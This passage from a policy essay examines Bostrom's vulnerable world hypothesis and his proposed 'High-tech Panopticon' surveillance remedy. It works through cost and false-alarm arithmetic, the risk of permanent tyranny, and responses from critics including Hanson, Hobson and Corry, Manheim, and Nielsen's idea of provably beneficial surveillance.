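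Present arrangements are far weaker than Bostrom's remedy. The main international law about private groups and weapons of mass destruction is the Security Council's resolution of April 2004. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but each state writes and enforces its own laws, and no inspectorate checks them. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate either. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin promised a nuclear dialogue, but it follows a declaration about war between states.

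### The High-tech Panopticon

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the Panopticon, a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time without the inmate knowing. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" applies the idea to everyone.

In Bostrom's sketch, each person wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects, and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide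 names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and AI watch for abuse by the officers. Encrypting messages would not hide them, because the cameras would record what people typed.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could use such a system. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already protect itself against a considerable share of easy-to-use weapons. How well this worked would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent work. The last condition is a serious problem in biology, because a camera might not distinguish a scientist growing a virus for a vaccine from one growing it for an attack.

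According to Bostrom, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year, less than half of what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

| Year | World GDP | Cost of the system | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market prices | about $88 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
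| 2019, purchasing power | about $135 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market prices | about $120 trillion | $1.15 trillion | just under 1% |
| 2026, purchasing power | about $215 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.5% |

Measuring GDP by purchasing power adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poor countries. When Bostrom published the paper, his claim was true only on that measure. World GDP has since grown enough, partly through inflation, to make it true at market prices too. Market prices are better for estimating the cost of cameras and servers, which countries trade, and purchasing power is better for the wages of local officers.

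In a country with output of $1,000 a head, the average cost of $140 a head would be 14 per cent of output, so richer countries would have to pay for the system there or accept gaps in it. If every person set off one five-minute review a month, the reviews would require about 4.6 million officers. At $20,000 each, they would cost about 8 per cent of the total budget.

Bostrom thinks a system at that price could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. That depends on the system working as intended. The calculation also leaves out the largest drawback, living under such a system, which GDP does not measure.

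### False alarms

If one person in a million were a plotter, as Bostrom guesses, there would be about 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. Because they are so rare, even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people:

innocent people flagged per plotter caught = error rate × number of innocent people ÷ number of plotters caught

If the system caught every plotter and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each plotter.

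| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total | For each plotter | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 | 50% |

Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter (the second row of the table). He also mentions a policy of locking up anybody who seems more than 1 per cent likely to attempt an attack. The world's prisons hold about 11 million people, so jailing 800,000 innocent people would increase the prison population by about 7 per cent.

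The table's figures are for a system that judges each person once. A tag that watched people constantly, with the same error rate every day, would raise 292 million false alarms a year, more than 36,000 for each plotter.

The system would also miss some plotters. If it missed 1 per cent of them, 80 would get through. With bombs that each killed a million people, they would kill 80 million, about 1 per cent of humanity and far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If the weapon spread by itself, keeping the chance of any success below 5 per cent would require the system to miss no more than about one plotter in 156,000. Engineers can usually reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms.

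In Bostrom's sketch, a flag leads first to a conversation rather than to prison. He also suggests showing an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. If a second check like this cleared 99 of every 100 innocent people, the number wrongly flagged would fall from 800,000 to 8,000, one for each plotter. But if reviewers wrongly cleared one plotter in 100, they would let 80 go. They might also make the same mistakes as the software if a plotter's behaviour looked normal.

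Bostrom also suggests milder versions, such as barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment instead of jailing them, or requiring only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags. Both would be far less intrusive, but a list gives no protection against a plotter who isn't on it.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Many people might accept such measures only once a real danger appeared, and Bostrom warns that this may be too late. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anybody might use it to cause mass destruction. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

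International agreement may be even slower. Governments have to explain the problem, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and one country may change its position while another is still deciding. Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both sides knew that a nuclear war could annihilate them, and the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, was a success. That treaty restricted a few industrial products made by a small number of companies, whereas anyone could make a cheap weapon.

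As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that a government build the system in advance but use little of its power until an emergency. He admits that this carries some of the same dangers, and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that officials might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and any later government that panicked or meant harm could use them.

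Bostrom offers two replies. The first is that designers could require several independent parties to agree before the system worked, and could show each official only the information needed for a decision. The second is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. Governments do build badly in a panic, but the second reply is weaker than it looks because a system built in calm times would also be available to people who could never have built one themselves.

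Bostrom does not say whether anybody should build any of this. He says there are weighty arguments on both sides and that he left out most of the arguments against it because readers already know them. He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one more reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. But he also thinks these changes may be the only way to achieve general protection, so the paper is more favourable to them than a neutral list of options would be.

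### A tyranny with no way out

The gravest objection is that the remedy could itself cause an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad ideology took hold, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

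Dictatorships have ended because foreign armies defeated them, crowds rose against them, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and universal surveillance would make an uprising very hard to organise. Bostrom mentions that a centralised AI police force might suppress resistance reliably, in which case rulers would not need loyal human officers. Even so, such a government might not be permanent. Rulers die, rivals quarrel over the succession, and nobody knows whether any government could last for thousands of years.

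A rough comparison shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that:

- v is the yearly chance that a weapon appears which would devastate civilisation without the system
- s is the share of such disasters that the system would prevent
- d is the chance that a devastation becomes an existential catastrophe
- c is the yearly chance that a tyrant captures the system
- t is the chance that the tyranny then becomes permanent

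Counting only existential catastrophes, building the system lowers the total risk if:

v × s × d > c × t

If the system prevented 90 per cent of disasters, 3 per cent of devastations became existential catastrophes, and half of the tyrannies became permanent, the weapon would have to be about 19 times as likely to appear as the tyranny to justify the system. If the weapon instead spread by itself and had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would only have to be about as likely as the tyranny. These numbers are invented, but the case for the Panopticon is clearly much weaker against weapons that destroy one city at a time.

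The inequality leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers. Many people would accept some risk of tyranny to prevent an attack that would kill 1.2 billion people. The inequality also leaves out the people a temporary tyranny would kill, and the possibility, which Ćirković raises, that repression would create more attackers.

### Who would decide, and for whom?

Hanson objects to how Bostrom frames the question. Research has found that more government brings many benefits and many harms, and Hanson thinks anyone who looks for new benefits in the distant future should also look for new harms. He cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can support either more government or less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He adds that policymakers responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology.

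Bostrom could reply that some rare disasters, such as nuclear war, deserve preparation, and that ignoring extreme cases also produces bad policy. But Hanson's point is a reason to prefer reversible measures, since people can undo them if they have misjudged the odds. Hanson suggests improving how well governments work, so that more government would do less of the usual harm. That would be useful whether or not the world is vulnerable.

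Other critics ask whose interests the system would serve. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposes a policy framework that protects humankind as a whole. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, describes this approach as an alternative to national security that recognises humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival. Sears's warning applies to surveillance because national governments would have to build most of the system, and rival security agencies might use it against each other or refuse to let outsiders inspect it.

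In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that replacing "nation" with "humanity" solves the problem. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, and they fear that a global security elite would do so through the existing hierarchy of states. Governments have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and have sometimes excluded whole peoples from both. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only the possibility of future harm. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but a government that guards against every possible harm always has a reason to keep them. They call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical embrace of security can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance".

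Ćirković, himself a critic of surveillance, thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures increase with the size of the threat. He is right that Bostrom does not recommend a Panopticon for the world as it is. But this doesn't fully answer their objection, because somebody still has to measure the threat, and the standby system would exist before anybody had seen one. The objection is strongest against Bostrom's remark that domination by one superpower could be satisfactory as far as the hypothesis is concerned. Hobson and Corry do not say what governments should do if anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

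### Dangers that surveillance would miss

Civilisation could also collapse without an attacker or a black ball. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that many useful inventions can together make a society fragile, because each comes to depend on the others. In a simple system that needs every part to work:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

where each F is the chance that one part fails. With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system fails 63 per cent of the time. Manheim's examples include modern farms, which rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and the car industry, which found after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that its various suppliers of metallic paint all bought their pigment from the same factory.

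Efficient companies have little reason to prevent this, because a firm that fails bears only its own loss, while the damage spreads to others. Manheim thinks global governance and limits on technology would plausibly reduce the danger, but preventive policing would not, because nobody has to intend any harm. The danger is possible but not established, and the hypothesis depends on several conditions, including that failures spread from one system to another and that engineers cannot return to simpler methods.

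Cheap weapons would also be more dangerous to a fragile society. Each attack would do more damage to one that depended on a few vital systems, so fewer attackers could devastate it. The Panopticon would be another of those systems. If the world relied on it to stop thousands of plotters, a software fault or a successful hack could leave all of them free to act at once.

Ćirković also lists Liedo and Rueda's *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (2021) among the discussions of Bostrom's suggestions, but its subject is transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Liedo and Rueda mention the vulnerable world hypothesis only in a footnote, as a topic they leave aside. They argue that people can never become invulnerable, and shouldn't try to, because vulnerability leads them to care for one another, but that reducing particular harms is worthwhile. A critic of total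 surveillance could borrow that reasoning, though it wouldn't help decide how much risk of mass death to accept.

Ćirković suggests settling space as a different general remedy. People could then test risky technologies far from everybody else, and a disaster on Earth would leave survivors elsewhere. He admits that this is not a near-term prospect. Self-sufficient settlements would protect better against extinction than against devastation, since most people would still live on Earth.

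### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen thinks Bostrom's remedy is extreme and worth considering only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is close. He suspects there are other solutions. But he also thinks people reject surveillance too quickly, and he asks whether anyone could design a system that suppressed catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now, with privacy and most scientific research intact. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance".

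Nielsen uses "provably" to mean mathematical proof where that is possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since mathematics cannot prove what people will do. He presents the idea as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-meaning people built the AI. Surveillance could also detect what people who were not well-meaning were doing.

Nielsen is hopeful because hardly anyone has tried to design a better system. Police states designed theirs to protect the regime. Most surveillance bodies have had little outside oversight, have rarely shared the work among organisations with different motives, and have faced no effective competition, so some improvements are obvious. Nielsen also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet such companies have done less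 harm to individuals than he would have predicted in 2000. He doesn't offer them as a model, and the comparison is weak evidence for a universal system because Apple has competitors, answers to courts and cannot arrest anybody, and its customers can leave.

One safeguard is to divide the keys among several independent bodies. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request.

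| Approvals required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that the bodies block a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals works much better than trusting one body, which would fail 10 per cent of the time in each direction. But the calculation holds only if the five bodies decide independently. A government that could threaten or replace the members of all five would defeat the safeguard, and it would be most tempted to do so in an emergency.

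SecureDNA's screening service is a small working example of the general idea. It encrypts orders for synthetic DNA so that it can check them for dangerous sequences without seeing what customers are making. This works because the service looks only for sequences on a known list, at a point that many orders already pass through. A system that had to recognise preparations for any kind of attack would have no such list. Cryptography could limit who saw the recordings, but it could not prove that the software had judged a person correctly, or stop a later government from widening the definition of a catastrophic act. Nielsen left the design of a full system to later work.
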